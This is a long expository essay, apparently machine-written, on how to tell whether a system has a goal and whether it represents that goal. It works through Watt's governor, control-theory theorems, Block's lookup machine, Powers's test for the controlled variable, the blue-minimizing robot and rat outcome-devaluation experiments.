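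However, impossible goals may not require a mind. Suppose a freezer's controller accepts any number as its setpoint, and someone sets it to −300 degrees Celsius. This is below absolute zero (about −273 degrees), so the freezer always runs at full power. An identical freezer set to −400 does the same. The two freezers respond alike at every physically possible temperature, so changing the temperature around them can't reveal that their settings differ.

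A representationalist can say that the freezers have different goals because they store different numbers. But their controllers also have different dispositions. If a technician sent both controllers a false reading of −350, which is possible even though the temperature isn't, the one set to −300 would stop calling for cooling and the one set to −400 would not. A defender of the dispositional account can use this reply only by attributing the goal to the controller rather than the whole freezer, because the false reading is an outside input to the controller but interferes with the workings of the freezer.

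Smith, too, would stop accelerating if his speedometer wrongly showed that he had passed the speed of light. But if he later discovered it was broken, he would start accelerating again. This is good evidence that he wanted to travel faster than light and not just to see a certain number. The freezer's controller cannot check whether its reading is false.

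## A steam-engine governor and whether it represents its target speed

The two freezers differ only in the numbers that someone entered as their setpoints. James Watt's steam-engine governor has no dial and stores no number, yet it keeps an engine's speed fairly steady as the load changes. A supporter of the representational account must either find something in the governor that stands for a target speed or deny that such a speed is its goal.

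### How spinning arms control the steam

Watt adapted the centrifugal governor from windmills, according to Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Firgelli's *Centrifugal Governor Mechanism*, a manufacturer's guide, dates the first steam engine with a governor to 1788. An upright spindle turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage connects the arms to a valve in the steam supply, and the rising arms partly close it. The engine then gets less steam and slows down. When it turns too slowly, the arms fall, the valve opens wider and the engine speeds up.

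Let L be the length of each arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and ω the spindle's speed in radians per second. Ignoring the weight of the arms and the effort of moving the valve, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where:

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

A higher speed makes the right-hand side smaller and the angle larger. Each arm angle therefore has its own steady speed, so the governor cannot hold the same speed under every load. A heavier load requires more steam, but the valve opens wider only if the arms are lower, and the arms stay lower only if the engine turns more slowly. Engineers call this loss of speed *droop*.

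Suppose the arms are 15 cm long and the spindle turns as fast as the engine, which settles at 100 turns a minute without a load and at 96 under full load:

| Load | Valve opening | Arm angle | Turns per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 53.4° | 100 |
| Half | 60% | 51.6° | 98 |
| Full | 100% | 49.7° | 96 |

Even without a load, the engine needs some steam to overcome its own friction.

### Which speed is the goal

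We could find the heater's setpoint by calculating the temperature at which its output would fall to zero. The governor closes the valve by 20 percentage points for each extra turn per minute, so the valve would be fully closed at 101 turns per minute. But the engine never settles at 101, because friction would slow it down without steam. It is hard to believe that 101 is the governor's goal.

One could instead choose 100 turns a minute as the target, since the engine runs at that speed without a load. But an owner who needs 96 to drive a mill would say the unloaded engine runs too fast.

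One could also say that the goal is a range. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines regulation this way, and gives the example of a good thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Yet the governor responds to changes within its range. When the load rises from none to half, the speed falls only from 100 to 98, but the valve still opens much wider. A defender of the range could reply that the speed would soon drop below 96 if the valve didn't open.

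Engineers can reduce droop by narrowing the governor's speed range. According to an article in Farm Collector, a narrower range makes a spring governor more sensitive, but it also makes the engine more likely to "hunt", meaning its speed keeps fluctuating.

A supporter of the dispositional account can accept that there is no single answer. The table describes what the governor is disposed to do, and "somewhere around 98" may be as precise a goal as this disposition supports. Some regulating mechanisms have even less of a target. CodeCogs' *engine governors* describes inertia governors, which respond to the engine's acceleration. A governor that responded only to acceleration would resist every change in speed but would not return the engine to any particular speed.

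### Whether the arm angle represents the engine's speed

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that Watt's governor works without representations, and proposed it as a model for how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, the device measures the steam pressure, calculates how much to change it, works out how far to move the valve and then moves it. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps.

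Van Gelder and Bechtel agree that a representation stands in for something else, but they disagree about whether the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed. Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He added that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. The two don't even correlate properly while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to catch up. His deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation to describe.

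Bechtel replies that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert it into a form that could. To understand the governor, one has to see that the arm angle registers the speed. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, and requires that something use the representation, as the valve mechanism does here. The angle's lag behind the speed doesn't matter if representations can be wrong or out of date. Nor does it matter that the angle and the speed influence each other, because one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it.

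Bechtel draws on two theories of representation. Fred Dretske held that a state represents something if its function is to carry information about it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, carries information about temperature. Ruth Millikan gave more weight to how the rest of the system uses the state. On her theory, if a radiation-leak detector gave only false alarms because there had never been a leak, its alarms would still represent leaks. The arms of Watt's governor seem to represent the engine's speed on either theory, since Watt added them to register the speed and the valve mechanism uses them for that purpose.

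The position of the arms can also misrepresent the engine's speed. Suppose a belt drives the spindle and starts to slip. The arms fall, just as they would if the engine had slowed down, so the valve opens and the engine runs too fast. It is natural to say the governor is responding to a false reading.

But one could explain the same fault by saying only that the spindle slowed and the arms fell. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, discusses William Ramsey's similar worry that states which merely respond to something are more like relay switches than representations. The immune system, for example, reliably responds to infections, but nobody would say that its function is to represent them. So Bechtel has shown that the arms represent the speed in a weak sense, but not that this sense is strong enough for a theory of the mind.

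### Representing a target

Even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent the engine's current speed, not its target speed. A measurement of the current speed should change whenever the speed changes, whereas a record of the target should stay the same while the engine is missing it. The computational governor needs both to compare them.

Something can stay the same while a system is away from its goal without representing that goal, as the shape of a bowl does while a marble is away from the bottom. Representational accounts usually require two more things. It should be possible to change the target without changing the sensor or the means of acting. The target should also guide what the system does, either through comparison with the current state or through planning, in which the system predicts which actions would reach the target.

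If anything in Watt's governor represents the target speed, it is probably the length of the rod between the arms and the valve. This length stays the same when the engine is too slow, and an engineer can adjust it to change the speeds at which the engine settles. But the target speed also depends on the arms and on gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the arms would reach the same angles at about 40% of the speed, so the unloaded engine would settle at about 41 turns a minute instead of 100.

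The governor also has no part that compares the current speed with the rod. Its arms are in balance whenever the engine runs steadily, at 96 as well as at 100, so the balance does not indicate that the engine has reached a target. This is true even if one describes the balance as a comparison between the weight of the balls and the force needed to keep them moving in a circle. A thermostat's dial is a better candidate for representing a target because it at least corresponds to one temperature.

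Some philosophers distinguish *explicit* goal-directedness, which requires a representation of the goal state, from *implicit* goal-directedness, which depends only on how a system's causes and effects are organised. On this view, Watt's governor can be goal-directed only implicitly, while the computational governor can be both. The two kinds can conflict, as when someone with insomnia has the explicit goal of falling asleep but her efforts keep her awake.

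This distinction removes some of the disagreement between the dispositional and representational accounts, since each can be right about one kind of goal. Their proponents can still disagree about which kind people mean when they ask whether a system really has a goal.

Millikan described states that both describe the world and direct behaviour, such as a hen's food call, which signals to chicks that there is food and brings them to it. The governor's arm angle might be similar, because it indicates that the engine is fast and also closes the valve. Even then, the angle would be an instruction about the valve and would not represent a target speed.

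Ward argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to descriptive states, such as those in perception, and asks when a directive state is a representation. Ward says it must contribute to a specific outcome and be able to do so through different behaviours. A person's intention to get a missing ingredient for dinner qualifies because she could go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A heartbeat doesn't qualify, because it distributes nutrients in only one way. Ward also denies that the governor's arm angle represents a valve opening, because the arms can produce that opening only by moving the linkage.

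The rod may do better on this test if the outcome is the engine's speed. A small change in the rod's length makes a small difference to the speed, and a rod of a given length leads to different valve openings under different loads. Whether the rod passes depends on whether opening a valve by 60% and by 100% are different behaviours or the same behaviour to different degrees. The same problem arises for a heart, which can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and Ward recognises it. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation decide, or asking which differences matter to the part of the system that uses the state, but doesn't choose between these.

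Ward's condition is also partly dispositional. Suppose a state in someone's brain has always made her grasp things with the same movements, but would have made her use other fingers if she had lost one. Ward counts this state as a representation because of what it could do. So even on this representational account, one can't tell whether a state represents a goal from what it has done so far alone.

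### Whether good control requires a model

"Model" has different senses in the several theorems that seem to show that anything good at control must contain one, and most of these theorems take the goal as given. If they did show this, they might also settle whether the governor has representations.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, state that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which roughly means that its states must correspond to the system's. Suppose a regulator detects whether an engine's load is light, medium or heavy, and chooses a valve opening. Conant and Ashby count it as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Their proof shows that the simplest of the most successful regulators always chooses the same opening for the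 same load.

The theorem proves much less than the paper's title implies. Virgo and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover successful regulators that are more complicated than necessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator could satisfy the theorem by choosing the same opening for every load, which would hardly be a model of the load. The theorem also doesn't require a good outcome, since an engine that always ran at the same disastrous speed would have low entropy. *fixing the good regulator theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the paper has over a thousand citations and suggests that many readers may simply have trusted its title.

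Control engineers have a stronger result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. According to this principle, a controller that eliminates error completely, and continues to do so even if the controlled system changes slightly, must contain a part that can produce the same kind of pattern over time as the disturbances and targets it handles.

When the load and the target are constant, this part is an integrator, which adds up the error over time. For example, a motor could move the steam valve according to the rule:

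rate of change of valve opening = c(100 − speed)

Here c is a positive constant. If the engine settles at all, it settles at exactly 100, because at any other speed the valve is still moving. Under a heavier load, the valve comes to rest wider open, but the speed is the same. Watt's governor has droop because it lacks an integrator, so it can't hold the valve at different openings at the same speed.

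The "model" in this principle is the integrator's ability to hold a constant value, matching the constant load. If the load rose and fell at a fixed frequency, perfect control would require a part that could oscillate at the same frequency. The principle therefore constrains the controller's internal organisation, but it does not require an explicit representation of the engine. The number 100 in the equation is a better candidate for a representation of the target speed, and this governor, unlike Watt's, has a single speed at which it stops adjusting the valve.

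Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem by weakening the notion of a model. An observer first chooses which states are acceptable, such as engine speeds between 90 and 105. The governor counts as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of governor and engine that the pair never leaves once in it. The observer can then interpret each state of the governor as a belief. When the arms are at a certain angle, the governor "believes" that the engine is in one of the states paired with that angle in the set. The theorem shows that these beliefs always change consistently with new readings and always imply that the engine is in an acceptable state.

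Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one state, so the observer attributes one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. They accept that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although whether an interpretation fits is a fact about the system. Their theorem therefore supports the interpretive account more than the representational one. The theorem doesn't determine which speed is the governor's goal, because the observer supplies the goal by choosing the acceptable states.

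Richens and colleagues consider more capable agents, which can carry out many different goals given to them as instructions. They prove that if such an agent does well enough on goals with many steps, one can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with some probability that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter lets the robot either raise its left arm and then try to get at most 30 successes in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then try to get more than 30. A competent robot will choose the option that is more likely to succeed. By varying the number 30 and noting where the robot switches arms, the experimenter can estimate the probability.

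If the true probability is P, the error in this kind of estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything around them.

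The theorem does not cover Watt's governor, which has only one task. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can achieve immediate results perfectly without its choices revealing anything about how the environment works. If someone reverses the governor's linkage, the rising arms open the valve and the engine runs faster and faster, which makes the governor's lack of a model obvious. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the similar example of a thermostat that is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater and makes a cold room colder. To cope with such changes, a system would need to keep track of what its actions do.

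"Containing" a model means only that someone could extract it from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

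The theorem also starts from a known goal. If a delivery drone leaves a pizza on a motorway, it may have a bad map or a bad goal. Levine points out that without further assumptions, we can't work out both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems to have all the right dispositions without any of the right inner organisation. Its programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as sensible as a thinking person's, but Block held that the only intelligence it has is that of its programmers.

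Block was writing about intelligence, but we can adapt his machine to goals. Suppose that in every stored conversation, the machine's side tries to buy the other person's house. If the owner refuses an offer, the machine offers more, and if the owner changes the subject, it eventually returns to the house. It is as persistent and flexible as a determined buyer. Yet it has no separate state that stands for buying the house, and changing its goal would mean rewriting most of the table.

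A dispositionalist might reply that the machine and a human buyer have different dispositions, because damage to one line of the table would affect only one answer. But damaging the table changes the machine, so this difference doesn't count under the dispositional account. The fact that the table runs out after an hour doesn't help the dispositionalist much either, since Block could imagine a longer one.

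It is better to accept that Block's machine has the goal. Suppose someone replaces Watt's governor with a device that measures the engine's speed and looks up the valve opening in a table. If the engine behaves as before, it would be strange to say that it has lost the goal of running at a steady speed. People may resist saying that Block's machine wants the house, but that is probably because wanting suggests thought and feeling, and a thermostat can have a goal without either.

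A representationalist can answer that the machine only mimics a buyer. Each reply comes from a separate entry, and only the programmers' planning explains why all the entries serve the same end. This is a good reason to deny that the machine has an explicit goal, but it doesn't rule out an implicit one, because a system's goal doesn't have to depend on where its organisation came from.

The world-model theorem can't settle whether the governor represents its target speed, because the theorem applies to agents with any inner design. If a lookup table did well enough on the required range of goals, one could extract a model of the environment from its choices, just as one could with an agent that plans. The theorem is therefore about dispositions, even though its wording suggests a model inside the agent.

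Nobody could build Block's machine. If the other person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that converses this flexibly must therefore produce its answers from something much more compact, and researchers who try to decode goals from neural networks hope to find out what it is. It might be a stored goal combined with planning, or a large collection of habits that happen to serve the same end.

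## People tracking a target on a screen

An engineer can find the speeds a governor maintains by measuring its arms and linkage. A person's setpoints are harder to measure, so the control engineer William Powers looked for a way to identify them from outside. In the *test for the controlled variable*, an experimenter disturbs various things and observes which disturbances the system counteracts, since a system will counteract disturbances to whatever it is controlling.

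The test belongs to perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions at values they set themselves. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that psychologists had misread Wiener's diagram of a feedback loop. The diagram labels the setpoint an "input" because a machine's user sets it from outside, and psychologists took the word to mean a stimulus. In an organism the setpoint comes from inside, and Powers thought "purpose" was another name for it. Mansell and Carey (2015) explain in *A perceptual control revolution?* that the theory arranges control systems in a hierarchy, in which higher systems act by changing the setpoints of lower ones. For example, a tennis player who wants to win a match sets herself the goal of keeping the ball in the court.

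### How the test works

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change this variable by a known amount if the system did nothing.
3. See how much the variable actually changes. If it changes by the full amount, the guess was wrong.
4. If it changes much less, check that the system's own action is cancelling the disturbance and that the system can sense the variable. Blocking either the action or the sense should let the disturbance have its full effect.
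5. Try other disturbances, and revise the guess until it survives them.

A marble in a bowl fails the fourth step because it has no sensor to block.

In Powers's rubber band demonstration, two people stand at a whiteboard with two rubber bands knotted together. Each person pulls one band with a pen. The leader moves freely, while the volunteer has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot.

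The volunteer's drawing changes completely if the leader moves differently, so the volunteer is not controlling its shape, although an observer might guess that the volunteer is drawing something. The volunteer may just be doing the opposite of whatever the leader does. To test this, the observer could ask the leader to keep still and then push the knot off the dot with a finger. A volunteer who was only mirroring the leader would do nothing, but one who was controlling the knot would pull it back. The knot should also drift if the volunteer shuts their eyes or keeps the pen still.

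People who can only watch rarely work out what the volunteer was told to do. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed a half-minute video of the demonstration to 102 people at university open days, and none of them worked out the instruction. In an online version, 26 of 203 people who had not seen it before got it right. Wrong answers included drawing a map of Crete and drawing two kangaroos boxing. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. Of those told to do so, 5 of 40 were right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen. The video contained the evidence, because the knot stayed near the dot while the leader pulled on it. But viewers had to consider the knot's position as a possible goal before they could recognise its stillness as evidence.

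In principle, the test also works on animals. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, suggests that beavers may build dams to control the noise of running water. If so, a beaver that hears this noise from a loudspeaker should pile material around the speaker until the noise stops. Marken notes that nobody has systematically tested dam building this way.

### Why cause-and-effect experiments can mislead

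In an ordinary experiment, researchers change one thing and look for an effect on another. In Powers's test, the sign of control is that a disturbance has very little effect. With the thermostat heater, the room cooled by one degree on the cold day instead of ten. Someone looking for a link between the weather and the indoor temperature might conclude that the weather hardly matters.

Powers measured control with a *stability factor*:

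S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The expected variance is how much the variable would vary if the system did nothing. The stability factor, S, is zero when there is no control, and −9 when only a tenth of the expected variation remains, as with the heater. *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) reviews tracking studies and describes how Powers used this measure. In one experiment, a single handle moved four cursors at once, each with its own disturbance, and the participant kept one of them steady. The stability factor was between −4 and −9 for that cursor and between −1 and 1 for the others. It therefore identified the participant's goal even though the same hand movements affected every cursor.

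Correlations can be even more misleading. When people used a handle to hold a cursor still against an invisible disturbance, Powers found a correlation of about −.99 between the disturbance and the handle. The correlation between the cursor and the handle was close to zero, even though people had only the cursor to guide their movements. This is probably because an error in the cursor's position affects how fast the hand moves, not where it is, so the same error can occur with the hand in any position. Marken later gave participants the same disturbance twice. Their handle movements were nearly identical both times, but the cursor's movements were not.

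Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, draws a general lesson. Many methods of causal analysis assume "Faithfulness", which roughly means that causally connected variables will also be statistically related. A large class of control systems violates this assumption, and adjusting their parameters doesn't change that. (The simple heater is different in one respect, because its output is always proportional to the error.)

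Even a strong relationship between stimulus and response may reveal little about the system itself. If the thermostat becomes eleven times as sensitive, with k rising from 9 to 99, the heat output on the cold day rises only from 9 units to 9.9. But if the same sensitive thermostat is in a draughty room, where each unit of heat warms the air half as much, the output is 19.6 units. An experimenter who plotted heat against weather would mainly be measuring the properties of the room. Marken makes the same point about a cyclist who seems to become more responsive when the road is wet.

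### Controlling a distance or an angle

In a 2014 experiment, Marken used a version of the test to find out what people control when they follow a moving target. The target, an oval on a computer screen, moved up and down irregularly, and participants used a mouse to keep a second oval, the cursor, level with it. The horizontal separation between the ovals ranged from 0 to 980 pixels, or about 20 centimetres. The two participants were R.M., apparently Marken himself, and M.T. After some practice, each did ten one-minute trials in random order, with one easy and one difficult target at each of five separations.

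The obvious guess is that the participants were controlling the vertical distance between the target and the cursor. But they might instead have been controlling the angle of an imaginary line between the two. If t and c are the heights of the target and the cursor, and s is their separation, then:

distance = t − c

angle = arctan((t − c)/s)

Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target. At a fixed separation, small errors change them in almost the same proportion, so a model that controls distance can behave like one that controls angle if its response is suitably stronger or weaker. Varying the separation distinguishes them. An error of 10 pixels makes an angle of 5.7 degrees at a separation of 100 pixels, but only 0.6 degrees at 980. Someone who controls the angle should therefore respond more weakly and track less accurately as the separation grows. Someone who controls the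 distance should track equally well throughout. (At a separation of exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the simulation presumably used a small positive number there.)

The participants couldn't cancel a change in the separation by moving the mouse, so Marken compared their performance with computer simulations. Both participants tracked less accurately at larger separations. The angle model did too, while the distance model performed about equally well at every separation. R², the squared correlation between a model's performance and the participants', averaged .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model.

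R² measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight-line relationship, so the angle model could score .99 even if it tracked the target much better than the participants at every separation. R² is also the same whether the relationship is positive or negative. For R.M., the distance model improved slightly as the separation grew, so some of its .51 may come from a trend in the wrong direction.

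Marken then modified both models. He made the distance model ignore errors below a threshold, which he set higher for larger separations. With this change, the model matched the participants' overall performance well. The angle model matched their performance equally well once he added random noise equal to 3% of its output range. But the distance model needed four extra numbers and the angle model only one, and nothing in the distance model explained why the threshold should rise with separation.

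The models also differed in their detailed movements. At large separations, the distance model's cursor stayed a fairly constant distance from the target, while that distance varied more for the participants and the angle model. The angle model's movements were significantly closer to those of both participants.

This is good evidence that the angle model describes these two people better than either distance model, but other distance models might do better. For example, people can't look directly at two widely separated ovals at once, so a model with noisier vision at larger separations might also reproduce the participants' movements. The statistical tests compared separations within each person, so we can't generalize from them to other people. Ideally, neither participant would have known the hypothesis.

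The experiment would match Powers's procedure more closely if people held the cursor somewhat above the target while the separation slowly increased. People controlling the angle would raise the cursor further, whereas people controlling the distance would not. In this setup, participants could cancel the disturbance with the mouse.

On either hypothesis, the goal is to keep the cursor level with the target. The experiment tests which perception people use to do this, a finer distinction than everyday talk about goals usually makes. An observer who says only that M.T. wants to keep the cursor level has no reason to expect worse tracking at larger separations.

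### Later evidence about tracking

Parker reviewed thirteen tracking studies, including this one, and found consistent evidence that people track unpredictable targets using negative feedback. In one of them, the experimenters reversed the handle's effect on the cursor mid-trial. Participants pushed the cursor the wrong way for about half a second before they adapted, whereas a thermostat connected to an air conditioner would never adapt.

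The review also found serious weaknesses. Several studies had only one participant, who was the author. Most tested a model on the same data used to fit it. A close match may also prove little, because any model that follows the target well will resemble any person who does. Marken's experiment at least compared rival models. Hardly any studies used predictable targets, which people can anticipate, and in the one comparison that used them, a model without feedback performed slightly better.

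Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, collected much more data, analysing 45 one-minute trials from each of 20 adults. The last 15 trials took place at least a week after the rest. A model fitted to someone's first 15 trials predicted that person's later tracking better than models fitted to other people did. Although everyone had the same instructions, the estimated setpoints differed between people, and they stayed fairly stable over time. However, all the models controlled distance, so the study does not test the result about angles.

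### A robot that fires at anything blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires wherever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would probably conclude that its goal was to get rid of blue objects.

Alexander thinks this is a mistake. If a grey projector creates a hologram of a blue object, the robot keeps firing uselessly at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone covers its camera with a colour-swapping lens that makes yellow look blue, the robot destroys yellow objects and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander says that revising the supposed goal to fit each new case would be like overfitting a curve. In his view, the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and any goal belonged to the people who built it.

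A control theorist replied in the comments that explaining how the robot works doesn't show that it has no goal, just as explaining rainbows doesn't show that there are none. In the theorist's account, the controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the setpoint is zero, and firing the laser reduces the error. Alexander objected that the program contains no such variable, only a rule for what to do when the camera detects blue. The control theorist answered that a thermostat removed from its house also seems only to follow a rule for closing a switch when its sensor is cold. It controls the temperature only where closing the switch warms the sensor.

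In an ordinary room, the control theorist's guess does well on Powers's test. Whenever someone puts down a blue ball, the robot burns it, and the number of blue balls returns to zero. If someone covers the camera or disconnects the laser, the balls accumulate. The robot doesn't have to count the balls, just as a thermostat doesn't have to measure the temperature in every corner of a room.

With the lens on, blue balls accumulate while the robot destroys yellow ones, so it is not protecting the number of blue objects. A better guess is that it controls how much blue its camera registers, which fits Powers's principle that control systems control what they sense. A white ball would also be worth trying, since white light contains blue. Someone could object that the lens has damaged the robot, which still has its old goal but can no longer pursue it, like a thermostat whose sensor reads five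 degrees too low. That objection depends on whether the lens is part of the robot or part of its surroundings, which the test can't settle.

The hologram also counts against the idea that the robot controls the number of blue objects, because the robot fires even though there is no blue object there. But firing doesn't remove the blue from the image, so the robot isn't successfully controlling the amount of blue in the image either. Like the controller of an unplugged heater, it responds to the error but can't correct it. The hologram also shows how inflexible the robot is. A more capable system with the same goal might shoot the projector or even, as someone suggested in the comments, its own camera. Still, a system can control something by one method while lacking all the others, as a thermostat controls the temperature without being able to warm its own sensor with a candle.

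Alexander is therefore right that the robot doesn't have the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world. But executing a program doesn't show that it has no goal, since an electronic thermostat also executes a program.

*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, a reply from 2021, describes a robot that learned through rewards to destroy blue objects. It also describes a more capable version that discovers the blue objects are mostly dyed cancer cells and begins to target the cancer instead. Offering the robots undyed cancer cells and harmless drops of blue dye could distinguish them. This test would not distinguish a trained robot from Alexander's programmed one if the two responded alike to every disturbance.

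### What the test can miss

The test requires a disturbance, so it can't tell the working thermostat from the unplugged heater while their rooms stay at 20 degrees.

A disturbance can also be too strong for the system to counteract, as the cold day was for the weak heater, or as a target is when it moves too fast for a person to follow. A tester should therefore check whether the system acts in the right direction, not only whether the variable stays steady. Very weak disturbances are also poor tests, since a system may not respond to them. An on-off thermostat, for example, ignores any change that stays between its two switching points.

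Another problem is that if a setpoint can change at any moment, almost any movement could count as successful control. Parker describes an experiment in which Powers had a participant move the cursor in a varying pattern for part of a trial. Powers estimated the participant's changing setpoint from the recorded movements and put it into a model, which then reproduced the movements with a correlation of .998. The close match is weak evidence for the model, because Powers estimated the setpoint from those same movements.

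Thermostats and people can both pass the test, as a dispositional account of goals would predict. Passing doesn't show that a system represents its goal, or why it is controlling something. Changing a possible reason and seeing whether the system keeps controlling can help with the second question. For example, the volunteer in the rubber band demonstration will probably let go of the knot if the leader announces that the demonstration is over, while a thermostat will go on heating a house after its owners have moved out.

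## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

Animals and people can keep doing something after the reason for it has gone. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch. Someone may flick it because she wants to read, or automatically whenever she enters a dark room, even after the switch has broken. Psychologists call the first a *goal-directed action* and the second a *habit*, a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of the consequences.

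The movement is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. Powers's test disturbs the result that a system may be controlling. Psychologists who study habits instead change how much an animal wants the result.

### Making the food unattractive

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists explained all rewarded behaviour as habit. Under Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, a rat presses a lever because food followed its earlier presses, and it need not know what pressing does. Others, such as Edward Tolman, thought rats act on expectations about results. Both sides predicted a trained rat would press the lever.

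They disagreed about what would happen if the rat stopped wanting the food. In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food. In a separate stage, the experimenter makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat can then press the lever again, but no food arrives. If it presses less than a similar rat that still likes the food, it was pressing at least partly to get the food.

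The experimenter withholds the food during the test. Otherwise even a pure habit would weaken, because each nauseating pellet would punish the press that produced it. Without pellets, the rat can't learn that pressing now has an unpleasant result, so it has to combine what it already knows about the lever with its new attitude to the food. All rats gradually press less when food stops coming, which is why the experimenter compares two groups.

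*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. One group then developed an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less than the control group in the test.

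Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. A later test, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The training had been fairly short. According to Nelson, the rats earned 50 rewards for one press each and another 50 for an average of nine presses each.

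### How more training can remove the effect

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards for pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500, with every press rewarded. In a test where the lever delivered no food, an aversion to the food made the rats with 100 rewards press less. Among the rats with 500 rewards, those with the aversion pressed about as much as those without it. They did dislike the food, because they pressed less once the lever delivered it again. Nelson takes this as strong evidence that the longer training had turned an action into a habit.

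The number of presses only partly explained why rats became insensitive to devaluation. Adams trained other rats to press as often as the 500-reward group, but for only 100 rewards. Those trained over two days remained sensitive, while those trained over ten days did not. In another experiment, rats that received many free rewards with the lever out of reach also became insensitive, even though they had pressed no more than a group that stayed sensitive. Experience with the food therefore matters as well as practice with the lever.

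The rule for delivering food matters too. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, some rats earned food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brought more food. Others could earn food only after a certain time had passed, so pressing faster made little difference. Only the first group remained sensitive to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla, who trained rats on several responses and rewards, found that even long training did not remove this sensitivity. Repetition therefore does not always turn an action into a habit.

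Overtrained rats may also retain the knowledge they have stopped using. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats, the rats' pressing again depended on whether they wanted the food. Nelson infers that the rats had kept the association between pressing and food, but that another process had suppressed it. That process resembles the boron rods that prevent a chain reaction in a uranium pile, except that this mask is part of the animal. One of the rat's systems may still be disposed to press only for food the rat wants, even though the whole rat is not.

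### Weakening the link between pressing and food

A companion test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food attractive but makes pressing less useful for getting it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common version, in which the experimenter starts delivering the same food whether or not the animal acts, and reports that animals then become less likely to perform the action. In a harsher version, the omission schedule, pressing delays or prevents the reward.

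In a 1998 study, Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets, and each rat earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each lever. They then introduced an omission schedule, in which a sugar solution arrived every 30 seconds on average but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training pressed the lever that delayed the sugar less often than the other one, while the rats with more training pressed both about equally often.

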